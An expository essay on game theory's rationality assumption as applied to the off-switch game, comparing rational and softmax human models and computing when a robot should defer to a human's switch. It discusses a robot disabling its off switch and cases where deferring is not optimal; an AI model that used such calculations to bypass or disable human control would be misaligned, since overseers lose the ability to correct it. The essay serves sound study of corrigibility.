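# Game theory's rationality assumption and the partly irrational human in human-robot interaction

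## What game theory assumes about players, and the off-switch example

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people, firms or machines choose. Game theorists usually assume that each player picks what is best for her, given what she believes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that a well-known model of a human and a robot breaks this assumption because the human sometimes picks the worse of her two options. They say this makes the analysis "not fully game-theoretic", and they call the assumption an axiom. The assumption is less fixed than that word suggests, and the strength of their objection depends on which version of it is meant.

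### Players, strategies and equilibrium

*A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) defines a *game* as a description of what each participant can do and what each one wants, but not what they actually do. In an example from *The Rules of the Game* (Rasmusen, 2005), a firm called NewCleaner is considering opening a dry-cleaning shop in a small town that already has one, OldCleaner. If NewCleaner enters, OldCleaner chooses a low or high price in response.

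The two firms are the *players*, decision-makers who each choose based on their own payoffs. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well a player does. In a normal economy, entry followed by a high price brings each firm 100 (in thousands of dollars), while entry followed by a low price costs NewCleaner 100 and OldCleaner 50. Neither firm knows whether a recession is coming. Rasmusen models this uncertainty with a *chance move*, in which an imaginary participant called Nature draws a recession with probability 0.3. In a recession, each operating firm earns 60 less. Rasmusen calls Nature a pseudo-player because it has no payoffs.

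A *strategy* is a rule for what a player does in every situation she might face. "High price if NewCleaner enters, low price if it stays out" is one of the four strategies open to OldCleaner. A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what she believes the others will do. After entry, OldCleaner expects 82 from a high price (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) and −68 from a low one, so the high price is its best reply. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. It is a Nash equilibrium here for NewCleaner to enter and OldCleaner to charge a high price whatever happens, because neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

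The same game has another, stranger equilibrium, in which OldCleaner plans to set a low price if NewCleaner enters and a high price if it stays out. NewCleaner would lose an average of 118 by entering, so it stays out, and OldCleaner collects an expected 282 without having to start the price war. Both strategies are best replies, but if NewCleaner did enter, OldCleaner would lose 150 by sticking to its plan. Game theorists call this an empty threat. They rule it out with a condition called subgame perfection, which requires a sensible choice at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The condition matters for robots with off switches because the human also moves second, and sometimes never gets to move.

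Some games have no equilibrium in which the players simply pick an action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Whichever face the first player settles on, the second can exploit the choice. The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, which leave the choice to a random device, and each player shows heads with probability one half. In a mixed equilibrium, every action a player might take is a best reply to the other's strategy, so she loses nothing by randomising. A rational player can therefore choose at random, but she cannot give any weight to an option that is worse for her.

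Game theory needs one more device for players who do not know each other's payoffs. Suppose, as an addition to Rasmusen's example, that OldCleaner's owner may enjoy a price war for its own sake. His private characteristics, which NewCleaner knows only as probabilities, are his *type*. The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Hart and Neyman (1995), in *Game and Economic Theory*, describe a type as a possible preference ordering together with a set of beliefs. The *Harsanyi transformation* turns doubt about a player into a chance move at the start of the game. Nature draws the owner's type, and only the owner sees the draw. If the fighting type has probability q, entry is worth 82(1 − q) − 118q, or 82 − 200q, and NewCleaner should enter as long as q is below 0.41. Both types of owner are rational here, since the fighter enjoys the price war. Wängberg and colleagues later apply this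 feature to the human.

### What "rational" asks of a player

Osborne and Rubinstein base game theory on the assumptions that decision-makers are "rational" and that they reason strategically. Being rational here means pursuing well-defined objectives that come from outside the model. Reasoning strategically means taking into account what one knows or expects of others' behaviour.

Rasmusen excludes the customers of the two dry cleaners from the game because they react to prices without any thought of changing anyone's behaviour. He treats them as parameters of the environment. Likewise, two newspaper publishers in one city are in a game with each other but not with their readers. An electric company deciding whether to build a power plant may face a very hard choice, but it has a *decision problem* rather than a game, because it is a single rational agent choosing in an uncertain environment.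 Osborne and Rubinstein define players more broadly, allowing a government, an animal or even a flower, provided the modeller can attach a preference ranking to it (for the flower, its chances of reproducing). The textbooks therefore differ on whether a player has to be conscious of the others, but they agree that a player has preferences and that her actions serve them.

"Rational" can refer to requirements of quite different strength, though. The weakest is consistent preferences. The chooser can rank any two consequences, her ranking has no cycles, and she takes the best option available. She also uses the same ranking whatever options are available. A diner violates this last condition if she prefers fish to meat, but meat to fish when soup is also on offer. Without uncertainty, Osborne and Rubinstein require nothing more.

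Under uncertainty, they require a player to behave as if she maximised expected utility: she attaches a number to each consequence and a probability to each state of the world, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Hart and Neyman quote a version from the game theorist Robert Aumann: "A player is rational if he maximizes his utility given his information." This definition doesn't require her beliefs to be accurate. Rasmusen first has NewCleaner guess that OldCleaner is equally likely to choose either price. Entry then has an expected payoff of −18, the average of 82 and −118, so NewCleaner stays out. That choice is rational by Aumann's definition, but it is a mistake because OldCleaner would never choose the low price.

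NewCleaner could have avoided the mistake by working out what a payoff-maximising OldCleaner would do. That requires knowing OldCleaner's payoffs and knowing that it is rational. Push this to the limit and the result is *common knowledge* of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is by far the strongest demand, and much of game theory manages without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a breakdown, adapted from work by Adam Brandenburger, of what suffices for each way of solving a game:

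- To discard a strategy that does worse than another whatever the opponents do, a player needs only to be rational and to know her own payoffs.
- To repeat the exercise on what remains, round after round, the players need about as many layers of knowledge about each other as there are rounds.
- Common knowledge of the game and of rationality suffices for *rationalizability*, which keeps only strategies that are best replies to some belief a rational player could hold about rational opponents.
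- For a Nash equilibrium without mixing it is enough that the players are rational and know what the others will choose.

Hart and Neyman report that Aumann's later work also indicated, contrary to a common belief in the profession, that Nash equilibrium does not necessarily need common knowledge of rationality. Knowing the other players' choices is also a demanding requirement, and in a game played only once it is often hard to see where that knowledge would come from.

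The mildest demand, that players have consistent preferences, is the one that matters for the dispute about robots. A human who moves last and knows exactly what each of her two options is worth to her doesn't have to guess an opponent's move or weigh probabilities, so consistent preferences are enough to determine her choice. If she still sometimes picks the worse option, she fails to meet the minimum that any of these authors require, rather than a stronger requirement about infinite layers of knowledge.

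Wängberg and colleagues write that such a human "contradicts the axiom of rationality in game theory", but game theorists have no agreed list of axioms that could include it. Expected utility theory does rest on axioms about one person's preferences, and Aumann gave axioms for a particular way of dividing payoffs within a group. But Osborne and Rubinstein describe game theory in general as "a bag of analytical tools", and Rasmusen, in a later edition of the textbook that Wängberg and colleagues cite for the Harsanyi transformation, calls it "a modelling tool, not an axiomatic system". In one branch, evolutionary game theory, players do not deliberate, and each carries a fixed strategy, as an animal carries an inherited trait.

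So "axiom" is best read as "standing assumption". A model can drop this assumption without contradicting itself, but the modeller must then recheck any results that others proved for rational players before using them. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that experimental psychologists constantly attack the assumption and keep finding severe limits to where it applies, and they do not claim that it is true of people.

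### The rules of the off-switch game

The disputed model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot has a reason to let a human control its off switch. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a holiday for its owner. It moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once (for example, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or defer to the human. If it defers, it announces its plan and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

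The payoffs use a single unknown number, U_a, the value of the action to the human. A robot that is off is worth 0, so she would rather have it off if U_a is negative.

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U_a | U_a |
| Defers | 0 | U_a |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the middle row. The human knows U_a, but the robot has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot write her utility function down correctly and give it to the robot, since otherwise there would be little left to model. In the terms introduced above, U_a is the human's type. Nature draws it and only the human sees the result. Wängberg and colleagues redraw the game as a tree that begins with this chance move.

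The human's *policy*, written π, gives the probability that she lets the robot act when it defers to her, for each value of U_a. A rational human has π = 1 when U_a is zero or more and π = 0 when it is negative. At exactly zero she is indifferent, and setting π to 1 is a convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing such a human never expects to do worse by deferring.

Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee that the human will be this sensible. Suppose she plans to allow bad actions and block good ones. A robot that expects this will act at once or switch itself off, whichever looks better, without giving her the choice. Since she never gets to choose, she would gain nothing by changing her plan, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Her plan is an empty threat like OldCleaner's. To exclude this equilibrium, we have to assume that she would choose well if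 the robot did ask, which means applying the rationality assumption to her own move.

Each entry in the table is a payoff to both parties, because the robot's goal is to maximise utility for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call the game "cooperative". Wängberg and colleagues reply that they view it as non-cooperative, because the robot and the human may have different ideas about what is good for her. Both papers use "cooperative" to mean that the players' interests agree. In standard usage, cooperative game theory studies which coalitions form among players who can make binding agreements, such as enforceable contracts, and how they share the proceeds, while non-cooperative theory studies individuals who each choose their own strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that the names describe this difference poorly.

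Both papers analyse a game that is technically non-cooperative, since the human and the robot cannot make binding agreements. The game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have in mind is called a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two friends want to attend a concert together. Each gets 2 if both go to Mozart, 1 if both go to Mahler, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Both going to Mahler is an equilibrium, as is both going to Mozart, so identical interests do not guarantee the best result even among rational players.

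### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think that the rational policy fits everyone. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the child a big red off switch. To allow for error they give the human a *softmax* policy, in which the probability of each option grows with the exponential of its payoff. With payoffs of U_a for letting the robot act and 0 for pressing the switch, the policy is

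π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)).

The parameter β sets how error-prone she is. As β shrinks towards zero the policy approaches the rational one, and as β grows without limit she ends up tossing a fair coin. The formula gives these probabilities that she lets the robot act:

| | U_a = −3 | U_a = −1 | U_a = 1 | U_a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
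| β = 5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With β = 1 she blocks an action worth 1 to her about a quarter of the time, but an action worth 3 only one time in twenty. The odds of a wrong choice against a right one are exp(−|U_a|/β) to 1, so her errors thin out as the stakes rise. Only the ratio of U_a to β counts. Doubling every payoff and β together changes nothing, which means that a value of β tells us nothing until we know the units of utility. (A formula that multiplies U_a by its parameter, instead of dividing, runs the other way: there a larger number means fewer errors.)

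This human's choice depends on U_a, and becomes a coin toss only in the limit of large β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that dependence crucial, since it distinguishes being switched off by a person from being struck by lightning. But at every β above zero, and for every nonzero U_a, she has some probability of choosing the option she ranks lower. Wängberg and colleagues object to this feature, which a rational player's mixed strategy never has.

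They also doubt that softmax is often a natural description of human error, and they seem to be right. The causes of bad decisions they list include inconsistent preferences and lack of speed, as when a person tries to follow share trading that happens in milliseconds. Someone too slow for the task will not necessarily do better when more money is at stake. The formula doesn't fit the toddler either, because it makes errors rarer as the stakes rise, while a small child in a malfunctioning car is helpless when the stakes are high. One can still choose a β so large that the child's choice is nearly random at any stakes that matter, which is roughly how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the case. They present the softmax policy as only a very simple kind of suboptimality, meant for someone who occasionally makes mistakes when little is at stake.

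## Deciding whether the human counts as a player

Wängberg and colleagues state their objection in one sentence and leave the reasoning to the reader. Written out, it has five steps:

1. A player chooses a best reply. If she randomises, she does so only among best replies.
2. The human moves last and knows U_a. So whenever U_a is not 0 she has exactly one best reply, which is to let the robot act if U_a is positive and to press the switch if it is negative.
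3. A softmax human with β above zero gives both actions a positive probability.
4. So whenever U_a is not 0, she sometimes chooses an action that is not a best reply.
5. So she is not a player in the standard sense.

Suppose the action is worth 2 to her and β is also 2. She lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 and presses the switch with probability 0.269. Her average payoff is 1.46 (2 × 0.731), so her mistakes reduce it by 0.54 from the 2 a rational human would get every time. With a β of 0.5 the reduction would be only about 0.04, but step 3 would still hold, because the softmax formula never gives exactly 0 or 1.

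Her average loss is bounded because she rarely errs when the stakes are large. The loss is greatest, at about 0.28β, when the size of U_a is about 1.28 times β. With β = 2, she loses no more than 0.56 on average, however good or bad the action is. Her behavior is therefore always fairly close to a best reply, but step 1 requires an exact one.

Steps 2 to 4 follow from the rules of the game and the softmax formula, so anyone who wants to keep counting this human as a player has to dispute step 1.

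### Rational players also randomise

A person who chooses at random can still be a rational player. In matching pennies, for example, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random.

Rational players mix only between actions of equal value. In *Rational Choice*, a survey of the theory's philosophical foundations, Sugden (1991) derives this from expected utility theory, under which nobody can strictly prefer a mixture of two outcomes to both of them. If the human lets the robot act with probability q when U_a = 2, her expected payoff is 2q, so she does best by setting q to 1. Mixing is a best reply only when U_a is exactly 0. At that value, the softmax human chooses each option with probability 1/2 and makes no mistake. If the robot's belief about U_a is a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, it gives that value a probability of zero.

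The randomness in a mixed equilibrium also responds to payoffs differently from the randomness in softmax choice. In Sugden's variant of matching pennies, player A gets 2 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails. B gets 2 if A shows heads and B tails, and 1 if A shows tails and B heads. In equilibrium, each shows heads with probability 1/3. If A's prize for matching on heads doubles from 2 to 4, A still shows heads a third of the time, because that frequency leaves B indifferent between his two options and B's payoffs have not changed. B now shows heads only a fifth of the time. A softmax chooser, by contrast, picks an option more often when her own prize for it goes up. The human in the off-switch game also has no reason to be unpredictable, since the robot has already moved.

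A subtler version of the reply is that the 0.731 may describe only the robot's uncertainty about a human who never errs. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) uses an interpretation of mixed strategies in which nobody randomises. Each player takes a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other players' beliefs about it, which the paper calls *conjectures*.

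Uncertainty of this kind exists in the off-switch game. If the robot thinks U_a is equally likely to be 2 or −2, it expects a perfectly rational human to let it act half the time, because it doesn't know which case it is in. A softmax human with β = 2 also lets it act half the time, with probability 0.731 in the good case and 0.269 in the bad one. We therefore can't tell whether she is rational from how often she presses the switch overall. But the policy π gives a separate probability for each value of U_a. Once U_a is fixed at 2, a robot that knows she is rational and shares its ranking is certain she will let it act, so its conjecture has to be 1. For the conjecture about a rational human to be 0.731, the modeller must add something else that the robot doesn't know about her, as Wängberg and colleagues do when they let Nature draw her utility function.

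### The human as a chance move

If the softmax human is not a player, she fits most naturally into the tree as a chance move. Nature draws U_a, and the robot chooses without seeing the draw. If it defers, the human's chance move lets it act with probability 0.731 when U_a is 2 and 0.269 when U_a is −2. Game trees allow chance moves on different branches to have different probabilities. The robot is now the only player, so it faces a decision problem.

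The human is an unusual kind of Nature, though. Rasmusen's pseudo-player has no payoffs, whereas every payoff in this model is the human's. Her "draw" also gives the robot information about U_a, because she lets through more of the good actions than the bad. If the robot thinks U_a is equally likely to be 2 or −2, acting at once is worth 0 to it on average, and so is switching itself off. Deferring to the β = 2 human is worth 0.46, compared with 1 for deferring to a rational human and 0 for deferring to a coin toss that ignores U_a.

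Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) openly accept this description in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. They use the same softmax policy, put the word "game" in quotation marks, and write that "the agent is the sole decision-maker in our analysis". Their agent models the human's behaviour probabilistically.

Agrawal and colleagues then build a model that does contain a game. Several agents each choose at the same moment whether to act, wait for the human's approval, or switch off, and the value of one agent's action may depend on what the others do. The agents are the players, and Agrawal and colleagues look for Nash equilibria among them. They show that agents that would each wait for approval on their own can stop doing so when they have to take each other's choices into account. The model still represents the human as a softmax rule. So a modeller can use ordinary game theory while treating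 the human as part of the environment, provided the model has other players.

The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. Agrawal and colleagues, summarising the 2017 paper, describe the human in its predecessor as "an irrational player with a fixed strategy", and Wängberg and colleagues also speak of "an irrational player". That phrase is a contradiction if step 1 is part of what "player" means, which depends on how game theorists define a game.

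### Where rationality enters the theory

Aumann and Brandenburger start with a list of players and a set of actions for each, then define a game as a payoff function for every player. This definition doesn't require any player to choose well.

A player is rational in a state of the world if her action maximises her expected payoff given her information. A state includes everyone's actions, payoffs and beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger stress that this framework doesn't recommend or predict anything: "the players do whatever they do." An analyst can then ask whether a particular player is being rational.

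Aumann and Brandenburger's first illustration includes an irrational player. Rowena and Colin each choose between two actions. If both pick the first, they get 2 each; if both pick the second, they get 1 each; otherwise they get nothing. One of Colin's possible types thinks Rowena is equally likely to pick either action. The first action would give him 1 on average, but he picks the second, which gives him ½. They call this type irrational and continue the analysis. By their definition, the softmax human is also a player because she has actions and a payoff function, even though her choices are not always rational.

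The rationality assumption comes in when the theorist predicts how the game will be played. Aumann and Brandenburger give three conditions that together guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

The first, which they call a preliminary observation, is the familiar result that players' choices form a pure-strategy equilibrium if the players are rational and each knows what the others will do.

Their Theorem A covers two players who do not know each other's actions but do know each other's conjectures. If both also know the payoffs and know that both are rational, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might take a certain action. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, so that action must be a best reply to what she expects. The same holds for every action she thinks he might take, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

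With three or more players, two of them may hold different conjectures about another. Theorem B deals with this by assuming a *common prior*, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Everyone must still know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The other players then agree about what any given player will do, and the result is again a Nash equilibrium. Neither theorem requires common knowledge of rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that they cannot drop any of their conditions.

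A softmax human breaks the proof of Theorem A at the point where Colin uses his knowledge that Rowena is rational. A robot that knows U_a is 2 and knows her β gives probability 0.269 to her pressing the switch, which is not a best reply if she thinks there is any chance that the robot will defer. (In the off-switch game proper, the robot doesn't know U_a. To use the theorem at all, one has to treat the human's whole plan, with a response for every value of U_a, as a single strategy and average the payoffs.)

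These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can also "blunder" into an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger put it, and the softmax human can do this. If the robot is certain that U_a is 2, it acts at once, because acting gives it 2 and deferring gives it 1.46. The human then gets 2 whatever she had planned to do if asked, so her error-prone plan is as good a reply as any other, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. It is ruled out only by subgame perfection, which also requires her to choose well if the robot did defer. Step 1 of the objection therefore has to be read as the stronger demand that a player choose well whenever it would be her turn.

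Sugden's survey supports both sides on whether that demand is standard. He lists three conventional assumptions in game theory: that the mathematical description of the game is common knowledge, that the players are rational and commonly known to be so, and that they know every theorem anyone could prove about the game. Rationality is on the list, as Wängberg and colleagues would expect, but it is separate from the description of the game. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, end up dissatisfied with using such assumptions to justify Nash equilibrium, partly because of the common prior.

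Large parts of game theory do without the rationality assumption. In evolutionary game theory, for example, strategies are inherited. Within the classical theory, Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that players occasionally "tremble" and take an action they did not intend, and he used those trembles to sort good equilibria from bad. Sugden reports that many commentators found trembles unconvincing as psychology. Behavioural game theorists fit their models to how people play in experiments. In one of their equilibrium concepts, quantal response equilibrium, every player makes errors and expects the others to make them too. All of these researchers still call the decision-makers in their models players.

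So step 1 is true of the standard ways of solving a game, but not of every game. "Not fully game-theoretic" is fair if it means that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not derive the human's move from her payoffs.

### The dispute of 1982 and 1983

That still leaves the question of whether deriving the other person's move from her payoffs is a good idea. *Management Science* published a debate about this in the early 1980s, and its sides correspond closely to the two ways of treating the human.

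Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, started the debate by asking what happens to game theory if we treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. According to Levi's (1998) summary of their answer in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a player should estimate how likely the other players are to make each move and then maximise her expected utility. No principle of rationality determines what those estimates should be. Whether the others are rational is an empirical question, as is what they want, and she should use whatever evidence she has about how they behave. Players who all follow this advice may well not reach a Nash equilibrium.

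On this view, every game is a set of decision problems, one for each participant. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, Spohn likewise held that other people are parts of the outer world, though "rather complicated and often very dear ones", and that a player should assign probabilities to their actions as she would to anything else.

Kadane and Larkey concluded that textbook distinctions, such as whether a game has two players or more and whether one player's gain is the other's loss, seemed unimportant. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly became more important, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about the opponent. They also thought that the search for "solution concepts" had blurred the line between advising players and predicting what they will do.

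The robot in the off-switch game does what Kadane and Larkey recommend, which is to assign probabilities to the human's responses and pick the action with the highest average payoff. In their view, a rational human and a softmax human would differ only in the probabilities the robot assigns.

John Harsanyi, the economist who developed the idea of types, objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He defends solution concepts as attempts to say what acting rationally means when all the players expect each other to act rationally. He writes that rejecting them throws away "an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He adds that even when players don't expect complete rationality from each other, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations. Kadane and Larkey replied, and Harsanyi ended the exchange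 with his *Rejoinder to Professors Kadane and Larkey* (1982).

Knowing that the human is rational can make a large difference. When U_a is 2, a robot that uses the β = 2 policy with a rational human undervalues deferring by 0.54. A robot that assumes a rational human overvalues deferring by the same amount if she is the β = 2 human. Harsanyi is right that a robot should not ignore the human's rationality when it knows of it, but his argument gives no reason to assume she is rational when the evidence is against it.

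The information matters even more when players have to predict each other. Sugden discusses a short version of the *centipede game*:

| Who moves | If she or he stops | If she or he continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | A gets 0, B gets 0 | B moves |
| B | A gets −1, B gets 10 | A moves again |
| A | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 8, B gets 19 |

At the last move, a rational A stops, since 9 beats 8. B expects this, so she stops at her own move and takes 10 instead of 9. A expects that in turn, so he stops at his first move and both get nothing. But suppose B thinks A will continue at the last move by mistake with probability p. Continuing is then worth 9 + 10p to her, which is more than 10 if p is above 0.1. A softmax A with β = 0.5 would make that mistake with probability 0.12, which is enough for B to continue. If A expects her to, he should continue at his first move as well. On average, A then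 gets about 9 and B about 10, instead of 0 each.

Errors by one player can therefore change what the other players do, and a modeller who treats each player as a fixed chance move may miss this. The off-switch game is simpler because the human moves last and knows U_a. Her error probabilities don't depend on what she thinks the robot will do next, so treating her as a chance move loses nothing in this game.

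Sugden goes further and calls it "a fundamental error" to treat a rational opponent's actions as if they were states of nature. His reason helps Kadane and Larkey in the present case, although the claim seems to count against them. He compares the opponent with the weather. A meteorologist who puts a probability on rain in ten days' time can cite climate records, air pressures and a theory of how they change. Somebody facing an opponent who is rational by assumption, and commonly known to be so, has no such evidence. She has to work out what the opponent will do from the assumptions alone, and in a game like matching pennies this reasoning is circular, because what A should expect of B depends on what B expects of A. Sugden objects to combining common knowledge of rationality with probabilities that the theory cannot supply.

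A human who makes mistakes is much more like the weather. One can estimate the probability that she will press the switch when she shouldn't by watching how often she does. He also points out, about the centipede game, that predicting irrational players requires "a theory of irrational behaviour", which assumptions about rational players cannot provide. The softmax formula is a very simple theory of the kind needed, though it may be a poor one.

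Two notes in the same journal continued the discussion. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reviewed the issues and discussed some experimental results, which are relevant if the rationality of other players is an empirical question. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, took his examples mainly from bidding. He proposed a middle way and described two models in which competitors are influenced partly by a rational analysis of their situation and partly by other things. The softmax human fits the name "semirational" quite well, since her possible gains and losses affect her choice without determining it.

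Kadane and Larkey's side of the argument has since grown into adversarial risk analysis, a research field that advises decision-makers who face intelligent opponents. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) presents it as a decision-theoretic alternative to classical game theory and argues that the usual common-knowledge assumption is often unrealistic. It also points out a practical difficulty with games that have several equilibria, since each opponent may be playing her part in a different one.

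These analysts still use some of Harsanyi's information. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that the decision-maker treats the adversary's behaviour as random, but gets its probabilities by first asking what the adversary may want and believe. The adversary is therefore a chance move in the final calculation, but close to a player in the analysis that produces the probabilities. With the softmax policy, the robot likewise treats the human's response as random, while the formula derives the probabilities from her payoffs.

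### What the objection leaves standing

To decide whether to defer, the robot needs its belief about U_a and the human's policy π. For each possible U_a, it multiplies the payoff by the probability that the human would let it act, then averages over its belief. It compares the result with the better of acting at once and switching itself off. This calculation does not assume that the human's response is a best reply, so it would be just as valid if a thermostat gave the response. Wängberg and colleagues set out the same formula when they review the original paper, without claiming to find a mistake in it. They object that softmax and normal distributions are unrealistic, which is a separate matter from whether the human is a player.

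Standard solution theory, however, does not apply at the human's move. A modeller cannot call the robot's choice and the softmax policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game between the two of them. She also cannot carry over the result that a robot never expects to lose by deferring, because its proof relies on a rational human. For example, a robot that is sure U_a is 2 expects to lose 0.54 by deferring to the β = 2 human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this mistake by proving the result for a rational human and working out the softmax case separately.

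Treating the human as a player or as a chance move changes what the modeller has to defend. If she is a rational player, her behaviour follows from her payoffs, so the modeller has to defend the payoffs. If she is a chance move, nothing in the model explains her policy π, so it has to come from evidence about people. A fixed π also assumes that she keeps responding in the same way however the robot behaves. That assumption is harmless in a single round where she knows U_a for certain, but much riskier for a supervisor who has watched the robot be right a hundred times and has stopped checking.

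## Analysing the robot's choice when the human is a fixed random policy

Once a modeller has settled on a policy π for the human, only the robot has a choice left to make. Finding its best option takes four steps:

1. State the robot's belief about U_a, the value of the action to the human, as a probability for each value it might have.
2. State π(U_a), the probability that the human lets the robot act, for each of those values.
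3. Work out the average payoff of each option. Acting at once gives E[U_a], the mean of the belief, and switching off gives 0. Deferring gives E[π(U_a)U_a], because the human gets U_a if she lets the robot act and 0 if she presses the switch.
4. Pick the option with the highest average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues condense the comparison into one number, the gain from deferring over the better of the other two options:

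Δ = E[π(U_a)U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0).

If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If Δ is negative, the robot acts at once when E[U_a] is positive and switches itself off when E[U_a] is negative.

Suppose the robot wants to book a holiday. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the holiday is worth 3 to its owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once is then worth 1.5 on average, and the value of deferring depends on who the owner is:

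| Owner | Allows it if worth 3 | Allows it if worth −2 | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.43 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.12 | −0.38 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The robot should ask the first two owners and book without asking the other two.

If the robot would otherwise act at once, Δ equals the losses the human prevents minus the gains she blocks. The β = 1 owner prevents an average loss of 0.53 by stopping bad holidays (0.3 × 0.88 × 2) and blocks an average gain of 0.10 by stopping good ones (0.7 × 0.047 × 3). For the β = 5 owner, the figures are 0.36 and 0.74. If the robot would otherwise switch itself off, Δ equals the value of the good actions she lets through minus the harm of the bad ones she lets through. In symbols, Δ is the smaller of E[−U_a(1 − π(U_a))] and E[U_aπ(U_a)].

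### A rational human, a certain robot and a random switch

The main theorem in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper is that Δ is never negative if the human is rational. A rational human stops exactly those actions that would hurt her. Deferring therefore avoids the whole expected loss from acting at once, and secures the whole expected gain that switching off would give up. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and neither can be below zero. If the robot thinks that U_a could be either positive or negative, both amounts are above zero and it strictly prefers to defer.

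Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational chooser worse off on average. Here, the human's response reveals the sign of U_a. The result holds even for a very confident robot, but the gain can be tiny. A robot that is 99% sure an action is worth 1, and thinks there is a 1% chance it is worth −1, gains 0.01 on average by deferring. The model includes no penalty for asking. If the delay or interruption reduced the human's payoff by 0.02, this robot should act without asking her.

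Suppose the robot is certain of U_a. If U_a is positive, the human's only possible effect is to block a good action, so Δ = −U_a(1 − π(U_a)). If U_a is negative, her only possible effect is to let through a bad one, so Δ = U_aπ(U_a). (The paper swaps these two cases by mistake.) In both cases Δ is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if she is sure to choose correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that deferring is then optimal, in the sense of tied for best, if and only if she is rational. Wängberg and colleagues restate the result with a positive Δ, but Δ cannot be positive here, because a robot that already knows U_a gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfectly rational human.

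Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know the human's utility function exactly and still lack some fact about the world, known to her, that makes the action disastrous. Such a robot shouldn't be certain of U_a and may still have a reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' other negative result concerns a human whose choice doesn't depend on U_a. If she lets the robot act with the same probability p whatever the action is worth, deferring is worth p × E[U_a]. This lies between 0 and E[U_a], so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The coin-toss row of the table is an example. The robot is indifferent only if E[U_a] is 0, or if the human is certain to do what it would have done anyway. They see a parallel with Soares and co-authors (2015), who tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept being switched off, but at best made it indifferent.

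They say this happens when a modeller treats the human "as an ordinary part of the environment" and replaces her decision with a chance move. That wording is too broad, because the result holds only if the chance move has the same probabilities for every value of U_a. A softmax human's probabilities vary with U_a, so the result doesn't apply to her even when the modeller treats her as a chance move.

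Most real cases fall between the rational human and the coin toss. For those it helps to split Δ into two parts:

Δ = Cov(π(U_a), U_a) − |E[U_a]| × Pr(C).

The covariance measures how much the human's permission varies with the value of the action. C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done on its own best guess, so the second part is the expected value lost if her interventions were unrelated to the action's value. For the holiday, the covariance minus this loss is 0.88 − 0.45 for the β = 1 owner, 0.26 − 0.64 for the β = 5 owner, and 0 − 0.75 for the coin toss.

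Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a normal belief, where the covariance equals the variance σ² multiplied by the average slope of π. If she tends to become less likely to approve as U_a rises, the average slope is negative and the robot should never defer to her.

Both parts count against letting a toddler who is alone in a self-driving car switch it off. The car is nearly sure that it should keep driving to preschool, so its belief has little spread, and the toddler's button presses would hardly track whether something was wrong. The covariance is therefore very small. The trip is also valuable, and random interruptions would lose much of its value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the problem is the child's limited reasoning, and that the argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

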